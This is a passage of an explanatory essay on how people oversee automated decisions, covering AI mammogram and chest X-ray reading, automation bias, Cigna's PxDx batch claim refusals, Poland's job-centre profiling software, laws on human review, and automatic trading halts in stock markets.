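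Gommers and colleagues also report that the share of cancers caught at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This somewhat overstates the software's benefit. The two groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers at the start, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had found 420 in the software group and 355 in the other. Finding a harmless or very slow cancer raises the share caught without preventing any later illness. The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings, and the smaller number is probably closer to the benefit women will notice.

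One radiologist with this software did at least as well as two without it on 93% of images. Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and ScienceBlog reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark adopted AI largely because they lacked staff. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites that tests software in place of the second reader.

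### Mammograms that nobody reads

In MASAI, a person still looked at every image. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which the same program reported images that scored 1 to 7 as normal without a person looking at them. Two radiologists read the rest with the program's help. The images of all 31,301 women in the trial also went through ordinary double reading.

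The new method cut the number of readings by 64% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading. It also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, a larger increase than the researchers had decided beforehand to accept. It recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as those under double reading.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software cleared 19,917 images as not needing a radiologist. Radiologists doing ordinary double reading found 11 cancers among them, or one in about 1,800. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis, a newer technique that photographs the breast from several angles to build a picture in thin slices. The reported workload implies that the software cleared about 10,800 ordinary mammograms, with two known cancers among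 them, and about 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations, with nine.

A radiologist reading the cleared images would therefore find at most one cancer in about 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations and one in about 5,400 ordinary mammograms. At €5 a reading, that is around €5,000 and €27,000 for each cancer. False alarms may cost more than the readings. If she recalled only 1% of the women with cleared mammograms, she would call back 54 women for each cancer found. These figures make a decent case for keeping a human reader for tomosynthesis and a much weaker one for ordinary mammograms. But two cancers are very few to base a rate on, and the trial could not count cancers that both methods missed.

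The single reader may also be less useful than this suggests, because she knows the software gave the image a low score. The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the scores partly to make them more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. This makes sense across the whole set of images, but it could reduce her reading of a low-risk image to a formality.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained the first European certificate for software that reports mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The certificate covers only clearly normal images from organised screening, so a doctor must still read the mammograms of women with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Constantin also notes that the company's best-known study tested a different use of the software. In that study, *Nationwide real-world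 implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which included more than 460,000 German women, radiologists read the mammograms with the software's help. The best trial of mammograms reported without a radiologist is the one in Córdoba, which tested a competitor's product.

Vara credits the certificate mostly to its monitoring system, which tracks each site's equipment, the software's daily output and the rates of recalls and cancers. If these measures go outside set limits, the system returns the site to full reading by radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why such monitoring is useful. When British researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset the software's threshold.

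Monitoring should catch a sudden shift in all the scores caused by a new X-ray machine, but it will be much slower to catch a gradual loss of accuracy. A site that screens 20,000 women a year and finds six cancers per 1,000 finds about 120, give or take 11 by chance. It could miss a tenth of these cancers for a year without the total looking unusual.

Falling back on double reading also requires enough radiologists. In Córdoba, it would have meant 2.75 times as many readings. A programme that had already cut its staff to match the smaller workload with software could not take on the extra readings quickly, so women would wait longer for their results or tired radiologists would read faster.

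### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are harder to divide into normal and abnormal because they can show dozens of conditions. Software that reports them without a radiologist therefore handles only images that are very likely to be normal. It scores how likely each image is to be abnormal, reports those below a threshold as normal, and sends the rest to a radiologist. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed findings but saves less work.

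Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark tested software at several thresholds on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports that the software could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the normal images, depending on the threshold, and that even the loosest setting caught 98% of the abnormal ones. In a hospital where 400 of every 1,000 X-rays were normal, that setting would correctly clear about 211 and wrongly clear up to 12 of the 600 abnormal ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 12 show. According to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, the software often had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' original reports. But critical misses exceeded 1% when the researchers loosened the threshold further, so that the software caught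 only 95.4% of abnormal images.

An earlier study by Plesner's group tested ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, on 1,529 patients. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the software flagged 99.1% of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, nearly 27 percentage points more than the radiologists' reports. It missed about ten. The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, who may leave an old, harmless abnormality out of a report on purpose. The saving was small, at 11.6% for outpatients, the patients most likely to have normal images, according to Radiology Today.

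ChestLink has had a European certificate to report normal X-rays without a radiologist since 2022. The Verge Today reports that a British company, behold.ai, received clearance for a similar product in 2020, but that British regulators required a radiologist to review all its decisions. That requirement removed most of the reason to buy the product. Even Plesner's group, whose results favored automation, suggested that radiologists keep reviewing the automatic reports in the next, larger trials. This is a good idea for a trial, since the Shenyang laboratory found its five clots through this kind of review.

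### When the software is wrong

People who read medical images with software can adopt its mistakes instead of catching them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany measured this in an experiment published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

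When the software's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 45%. Automation bias was thus strong even among the most experienced radiologists. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic, because nobody's health depended on the answers and neighboring grades are often hard to tell apart. In MASAI, radiologists were willing to overrule the software: they recalled only 39% of the 1% of women it scored highest, despite instructions to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

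Radiologists can also give software too little weight. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without a program that was more accurate than most of them. On average, its predictions didn't make them more accurate. They underrated the program and treated its predictions as fresh evidence even when these were based on the same shadow they had already seen. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital would usually do best to give each case either to the software or to a radiologist, and only rarely to both.

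Christian Leibig of Vara and colleagues tested such a division on 1,193,197 past mammography examinations. The software classified the examinations for which its confidence was high and referred the rest to a radiologist, according to Health Imaging. The combination did better than a radiologist alone. But *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of such studies, notes that the comparison used only the first reader's decision, whereas German programmes normally have two readers. The radiologists had also read all the images. If they had seen only the difficult ones, they might have been more alert or recalled too many women.

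Joint reading does better in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, a 2026 study of past mammograms from the Middle East. Unaided radiologists caught only 55% of the cancers. With the software's help, they caught up to 84% and raised fewer false alarms. The best overall results came from combining the radiologist's and the software's decisions in uncertain cases. Readers who start from 55% have much to gain from advice. These results are compatible with Agarwal's if the gain from joint reading depends on how good the readers are and whether they can tell when to follow the software's advice.

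In the Córdoba method, software reads the easy cases alone, and people and software read the others together. This seems the most promising method at present because it uses radiologists' time where there are cancers to find, though no trial has yet compared it directly with leaving the software's marks off the images.

### Why a doctor still reads most images

By the end of 2026 the law permitted unread images in a few places, and practice lagged behind it.

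| Images | May software report alone? | Practice at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, United States | Yes, for diabetic retinopathy, since 2018 | More than 1,000 clinics, by the manufacturer's count |
| Mammograms, European Union | Certified in September 2026 for clearly normal screening images, where national rules allow | One or two radiologists read each image |
| Mammograms, United Kingdom | Not in routine screening | A large trial is testing software as the second reader |
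| Mammograms, United States | No, because federal rules require a doctor's interpretation | Usually one radiologist, often with software |
| Chest X-rays, European Union | Certified in 2022 for high-confidence normal images | Radiologists still read most images |
| Chest X-rays, United States | Apparently no product has permission | Radiologists read and sign the reports |

A European certificate lets a company sell its product for a stated use, but it doesn't oblige a screening programme to change its rules. The programme in Germany, Vara's largest market, requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, so it can't use the new mode until that rule changes. MedTech Dive reports that adoption will depend on each country's guidelines and readiness, and Vara expects no immediate change. The European Union's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems. Vara proposes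 that people oversee the monitoring system ("on the loop") instead of checking each image ("in the loop"). If regulators accept this, the Act would not necessarily require a human reader for every mammogram.

In the United States, the usual fee for a scan includes a payment for a doctor's interpretation. Medicare pays a radiologist only about $10 to interpret a chest X-ray, so a hospital that let software do it would save little on each image and might lose the fee. Radiologists also miss things, and their insurers pay settlements, but one additional $500,000 settlement for every 25,000 images read only by software would cost $20 an image, twice the saving. If the software misses less than radiologists do, total damages should fall, but the hospital or the manufacturer may have to pay damages that the radiologist's insurer would have paid. Outside eye screening, few manufacturers seem to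 have offered to accept that liability.

Malpractice law may also distort how radiologists use software when both read an image. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University found that mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if software had flagged it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to recall a healthy woman she would otherwise send home. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Spanish researchers want more study of the legal and safety questions that arise when nobody reads an image.

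In surveys, patients generally say they want a doctor involved, but how they act is less clear. Only 172 of the 106,106 women invited to join the MASAI trial at their screening visit refused, though the women knew that at least one radiologist would read their images. No screening programme has yet asked women arriving for screening whether they would accept a reading by software alone.

Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*, criticises two Pennsylvania radiologists who told a television station that they wanted AI to do their paperwork and leave the images to them. She objects that paperwork is not where cancers are missed. She is right that most of the benefit of AI lies in reading the images, but the radiologists have a point about the range of what they read. Mammography software looks for one disease in a standard set of pictures, while a radiologist may see a broken rib, a misplaced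 tube and a tumor on the same chest X-ray.

Programs that write whole reports are meant to cover that range, and their quality varies widely. At a debate reported by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, a radiologist named Hong said that across four such programs, the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%, and the share containing invented findings from 5% to 55%. A study described in ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) found 88.4% of one program's reports acceptable, about the same as for radiologists' own reports judged by that standard. Most of the chest radiologists surveyed still didn't think the program reliable enough to replace them. Warren Gefter, another radiologist, argues in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that autonomous reading would need dependable, real-time warnings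 when a program's accuracy drifts, and that these don't exist. Vara would disagree that they don't exist, but its system detects a much narrower kind of failure.

American companies are selling draft reports for a radiologist to approve. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review but doesn't authorise sales, to drafting software from Aidoc (2026) and, in November, from Harrison.ai. Aidoc promises that the clinician will keep final approval. If 12% of drafts are unacceptable, a radiologist who signs 100 a day will see about a dozen bad ones and has good reason to check closely. If a later version cuts that to one in 1,000, she will see one every two weeks, and the hospital will probably expect her to sign more than 100 a day.

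## Human sign-offs on insurance and benefit decisions

In January and February 2022, one doctor at the American health insurer Cigna signed about 121,000 refusals to pay for care, or roughly 3,000 every working day. By comparison, a radiologist who signs 100 computer-drafted reports in an eight-hour day has almost five minutes for each. Software had picked out the Cigna claims and so set the doctor's pace, but the insurer still needed her because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

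### Cigna's batches

Health plans generally pay only for medically necessary care, meaning care suited to the patient's condition by accepted medical standards. In a traditional review, a nurse screens a doubtful claim and then a company doctor decides. Former insurance executives told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, that refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore simply paid for many cheap tests.

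In March 2023 ProPublica described how Cigna had made refusals cheaper. Each claim carries one code for the patient's diagnosis and another for the procedure. Cigna's system, called PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", has a list of the diagnoses for which the company accepts each procedure. If the claim's pair of codes is on the list, the system can approve the claim automatically. If it isn't, the system sends the claim to a doctor for refusal. Former employees said doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

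Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An adult reads about four words a second, so a doctor could read about five words of each claim. At that speed, 300,000 refusals would have taken 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for almost 80 doctors.

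Cigna says the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. But even if the doctor with 121,000 refusals worked eight hours every weekday and did nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes with a list, but the software has already done that, probably very well. A doctor could add something only by considering information that isn't in the codes, such as the patient's symptoms and history, which are in the file she didn't open. She therefore probably caught almost none of the errors that matter most.

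In one case, a Cigna doctor refused coverage for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, who is a doctor himself. The test had confirmed his own doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a patient usually can't document a deficiency before being tested for it. About seven months after the test, a doctor outside Cigna overruled both decisions and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records and still made the wrong decision, so giving reviewers more time would not have prevented every error.

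Cigna replied that it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine tests, and that the system keeps nobody from getting care because the review happens after treatment. It also said that most patients pay nothing extra when it refuses a claim (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse. Cigna may have had that right for many of the claims, since a plan doesn't have to pay for useless tests, which raise everyone's premiums.

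But Cigna had little financial reason to find out which refusals were wrong. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A traditional review, at $200, would have cost more than the refusal saved. Five minutes of a doctor's time, at $150 an hour, would have cost $12.50, so Cigna could have afforded a brief look at each claim. But the company would have paid for it, and patients would have received most of the benefit. In the formula for the value of a check, *L* includes the harm from an error no matter who suffers it, whereas an insurer that looks only at its own accounts will count a wrongful refusal as a saving.

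### The lawsuits over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna had presented evidence that their insurance claims never went through PxDx. He let other plaintiffs continue to argue that Cigna had broken its duty to act in members' interests and violated California's unfair competition law.

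The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this promise. Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Hilton quotes him. He was ruling on whether the case could go ahead, so he had to assume the patients' account was true.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary but denied that it was an "algorithm". (Matching codes against a list is a simple algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.) In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. The patients called this review rubber-stamping.

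By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The two sides had proposed that Cigna respond in January 2027, and an earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. The documents may show how long the doctors spent on their reviews, but no court has yet ruled on whether those reviews were adequate.

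### Poland's three profiles

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. People in the first profile supposedly needed little help, and those in the second could apply for the widest range of training and subsidies. The third profile contained about a third of the unemployed, those the software rated furthest from finding work. In practice, most of them were offered almost nothing.

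The software scored answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a clerk filled in the rest during an interview. The clerk could then change the resulting profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, though nearly half of the clerks had done so at least once. A later count was higher but still below 4%.

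Clerks had to write a justification to change a profile, but not to accept it. The software recorded each change and warned clerks that the ministry could inspect it. Clerks also had little time. In 2014 there were an average of 234 unemployed people per clerk, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that clerks feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

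The clerks had more influence than the 0.58% suggests, because they also chose how to record people's answers. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some clerks ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person and others ticked a lack of job-search skills. In one office, clerks made sure homeless people got the third profile whatever their score. The people being profiled couldn't correct any of this because they didn't see the form. Some never learned that they had a profile, and there was no procedure for appealing against it.

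Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. But the decisive objection was a procedural one from the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which personal data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish the system, which ended in 2019.

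### What a low rate of changes can show

Polish clerks accepted more than 99% of profiles, but nobody had shown that the software was accurate. Internal documents show that officials adjusted the formula until it put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the other two, then later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. Such a formula might still sort people well, but the ministry did not test whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding work.

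Similarly, Cigna's software may match codes to its list perfectly and still refuse necessary tests, if the list is too strict or the codes describe the patient badly. Cigna has not published an error rate that counts such cases. Both sign-offs were therefore nominal checks rather than vestigial roles, though for Cigna this relies on former employees' accounts. In the hospital laboratory in Shenyang, by contrast, two people reviewed every result for two months before the software began releasing results on its own.

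Appeals provide some evidence of errors. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. People presumably appeal when they have a good case, so that success rate can't be applied to all refusals. Still, appeals overturned nearly one in ten of all refusals, and some of the unchallenged ones may also have been wrong. The figures include many refusals in which software may have played no part.

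### What the laws count as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

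Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies have an incentive to add a person at the end. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token review isn't enough to avoid the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way to avoid the rules on automated decisions. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, the Polish software would probably have been making the decisions, even with a clerk at the keyboard. The court didn't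 say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply.

| Rule | Applies from | What the person must do or be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22, as regulators interpret it | May 2018 | Consider all relevant data, with authority and competence to change the decision |
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Be a licensed clinician competent in the medical issue, and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
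| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | Make the adverse decision, because an automated system may not make it even in part |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | Have some basis for a refusal besides an AI algorithm |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | Be a medical director, review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | December 2027 for most companies | Understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to disregard, reverse or stop it |

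The American laws in the table concern medical necessity and mostly restrict refusals, so an insurer may still let software approve claims. This is a form of exception review in which people see only the cases where a patient stands to lose something. California's law would probably rule out the process that Cigna's former doctors described, because a doctor who sees only codes can't consider the patient's history. Arizona's requirement of individual review seems aimed at batch signing. Nebraska's law is much weaker, since a doctor could cite the insurer's coverage policy as a second basis for whatever the software recommended.

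None of these state laws protects everyone with private insurance, because federal law largely exempts health plans that employers fund themselves. Those plans cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. For these workers, a promise in the plan's documents, like the one in the Cigna case, may matter more than a state law.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that decide who gets public benefits. It was due to apply in August 2026, but McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, gives December 2027 as the date by which most global companies must comply. She complains that nobody explains exactly how to provide this oversight or who should do it. The Act does require organisations to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't specify how many cases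 one person may handle or what share of errors they should catch.

The Act might not have covered either of the systems described here, even in Europe. Its definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, as the Polish scoring formula did and as PxDx apparently does. California's law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", which is the better approach because an insurer can refuse 300,000 claims with a crude list as easily as with a neural network.

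### Whether a required human protects anyone

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. A rule that relies on this oversight then makes a flawed system look safe, so agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to defend. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review this evidence.

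The Polish ministry could not have met that standard. It presented the software as objective and the clerks as a safeguard, but had tested neither. Spatola similarly proposes that American agencies test whether officials can still spot a system's failures after long exposure to it.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, is more concerned about what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A **moral crumple zone** protects the system and its makers instead, because blame falls on a person who had little control. In one of her examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, investigators put much of the blame on the operators, though a control panel light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

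Her account fits the insurance doctors only partly. ProPublica named several of them, but the patients sued Cigna. In Poland, clerks took a risk when they changed a profile, because doing so put their own judgement on record. If they accepted a wrong profile, they had still followed the procedure. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes stronger pressure to agree with the software at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that used software to predict how long patients would need rehabilitation. Internal documents set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, and employees who missed it risked discipline. An employer that wants real review would have to protect people who disagree with the software.

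The Cigna litigation provides a good answer to Green's argument. The judge dismissed the claim that the plans obliged Cigna to pay, but allowed the claim based on the promise that a medical director would decide. If the plans had openly let software decide, the patients would have had a weaker case. A requirement that a company ignores can still give people grounds to sue, though the Cigna case has taken more than three years to reach a request for a class action.

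There is also a case for naming a human decision-maker even if she catches no errors. Someone who is legally responsible for a refusal can be made to explain it, and the person refused then knows what to dispute. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data was used to make it. But an explanation helps only if it gives the actual reasons for the decision. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, warn that general-purpose language models produce fluent justifications that only look like explanations. If a doctor signed a refusal letter containing such a justification without opening the file, her signature would make the letter more convincing without making it more accurate.

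The right to appeal to somebody independent seems more valuable than the initial human sign-off. Van Terheyden won because he reached a doctor who didn't work for Cigna, whereas an unemployed Pole in the third profile had no such procedure. Automatic refusals might be acceptable if appealing were as easy as challenging a call in American baseball. A batter can challenge a pitch within seconds and with little effort, but a patient may spend months pursuing $350. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. The PBS reporter Ali Rogin cites federal data showing that people appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals in 2021. At these rates, appeals correct very few errors, so they can't replace a proper first review.

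### Review times and audits

None of the laws in the table sets a minimum review time. Cigna would have needed about 75 full-time doctors to sign those 300,000 refusals if each doctor had been limited to 100 a day, a limit like the American one for cervical slides.

A minimum review time probably wouldn't make reviewers much more accurate, judging by the search experiments with forced waits and the reading times for cervical slides. A doctor required to spend five minutes on a claim could spend them looking at the same two codes. The minimum would more predictably raise the cost of refusals. If every refusal took five minutes of a doctor's time, an insurer would lose money by refusing very cheap claims and would probably pay them.

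Audits would directly measure how many refusals are wrong. California's law lets regulators inspect insurers' tools, and the Texas law lets the state's insurance commissioner audit them, but neither state seems to have published results showing how many refusals were wrong. Suppose a regulator chose 1,000 refusals at random and paid independent doctors $200 per case to review the full files, for a total of $200,000. If 5% of the refusals were wrong, the reviewers would find about 50, and the regulator could estimate the true rate at between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%. The regulator could also test the doctors who sign refusals, as airports test screeners with fictitious guns, by adding claims that plainly should be paid to the batches awaiting signature and counting how many the doctors notice.

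Poland's system would have been harder to audit, because no file records who would benefit from training. The ministry could have offered regular help to a random sample of people in the third profile and compared their employment rate with that of the rest of the group. This would have been a fairly cheap way to learn whether regular help benefited the people the software put in that group.

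## Human traders and automatic halts on stock exchanges

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, which is a long time on a stock exchange. A person takes about 0.2 seconds to press a button when a light comes on. By 2010, exchanges were trading in microseconds, or millionths of a second, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. A computer that handles an order in 100 microseconds could handle 2,000 of them, one after another, before the person pressed the button.

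Nobody can approve trades one at a time as fast as exchanges process them. An exchange that waited for approvals would have to slow down several thousandfold, and prices would often move before an approval arrived. People therefore set limits in advance, and computers apply them.

| Control | What the computer does | What people decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Blocks trades too far from the recent price | How far is too far |
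| Pre-trade risk check | Blocks a broker's orders if they look like mistakes or would exceed its limits | How much the broker may risk |
| Automatic pause | Stops trading after a large price move | How large a move, and how long a pause |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones | Who may press it, or what triggers it |

People are neither in the loop nor on the loop at the moment of a trade, except when somebody presses a kill switch. They have plenty of time to choose the limits, but must do so without knowing what the next emergency will look like.

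### The crash of 6 May 2010

The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traces that day's crash to one large sale. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, so selling them protected the fund company against a fall in the value of the shares it owned.

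The company used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The last time it had sold so many contracts, it combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell. This time the program sold 35,000 in 13 minutes.

The instruction would have been fairly harmless on an ordinary day. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that trading in the half hour around the crash was ten times the average. At a tenth of the volume, the program would have needed over four and a half hours to sell the 75,000 contracts. The heavy trading was not a sign of many buyers, because high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within moments, were largely passing contracts to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts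 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program responded to this trading by selling faster.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade over four days. They found that the firms that bought and resold within the day never held more than a combined 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The high-frequency traders among them didn't change how they traded when prices fell.

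By 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number they had bid for that morning. At its average speed, the fund company's program alone would have sold that many in about 23 seconds.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, had a safeguard against price collapses caused by chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the exchange's computer calculated that a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent, it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The computer then held an auction to find a new starting price.

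Trading paused at 2:45:28 and resumed at 2:45:33. The price then steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it was almost back to where it had been before the fall.

### What people can do in five seconds

In five seconds, a trader watching a screen could notice that trading had stopped and perhaps cancel an order, but she couldn't find out who was selling, read the news or telephone a client. Programs presumably placed most of the new orders. The pause could still help because it interrupted the chain of stop orders and gathered buyers and sellers into one auction, so sellers no longer had to trade with whichever buyers happened to be left. The computer started and ended the pause using numbers that people had chosen long before.

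It is hard to say how much of the recovery the pause caused. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so its selling alone wasn't enough to keep them down. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause, but the number of contracts on offer remained much lower than before. The five-second pause seems to have restored a sensible price without persuading traders to risk large sums again.

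The pause also covered only the futures market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. No one could have checked these trades as they happened, but people at the exchanges agreed that evening to cancel them. They had time because share trades then took three working days to settle.

Regulators then introduced longer pauses for shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that from June 2010 all American exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, a price limit has applied before any pause. For most of the day, shares in large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading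 pauses for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it's late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020.

A five-minute pause is long enough for a trader to telephone a client or read a company's announcement, and for a broker to discover that its software is malfunctioning, but rarely long enough to repair it. A longer pause also does more harm, because people with good reason to trade have to wait longer. On 24 August 2015, computers paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders work out what a fund is worth from the shares it holds, so delays and pauses in those shares made the funds harder to price. Many of that day's pauses were probably mistakes, like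 those people make when they override a machine that is right.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Pausing trading in one share does little to stop a broker whose software is sending bad orders for many shares at once. Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, sent such orders on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how forgotten code set them off.

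Knight's router, the program that sent its orders to the exchanges, could split one customer order into many smaller ones. Until 2003, Knight used a router feature called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight left Power Peg on its servers after it stopped using it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

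In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check his work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

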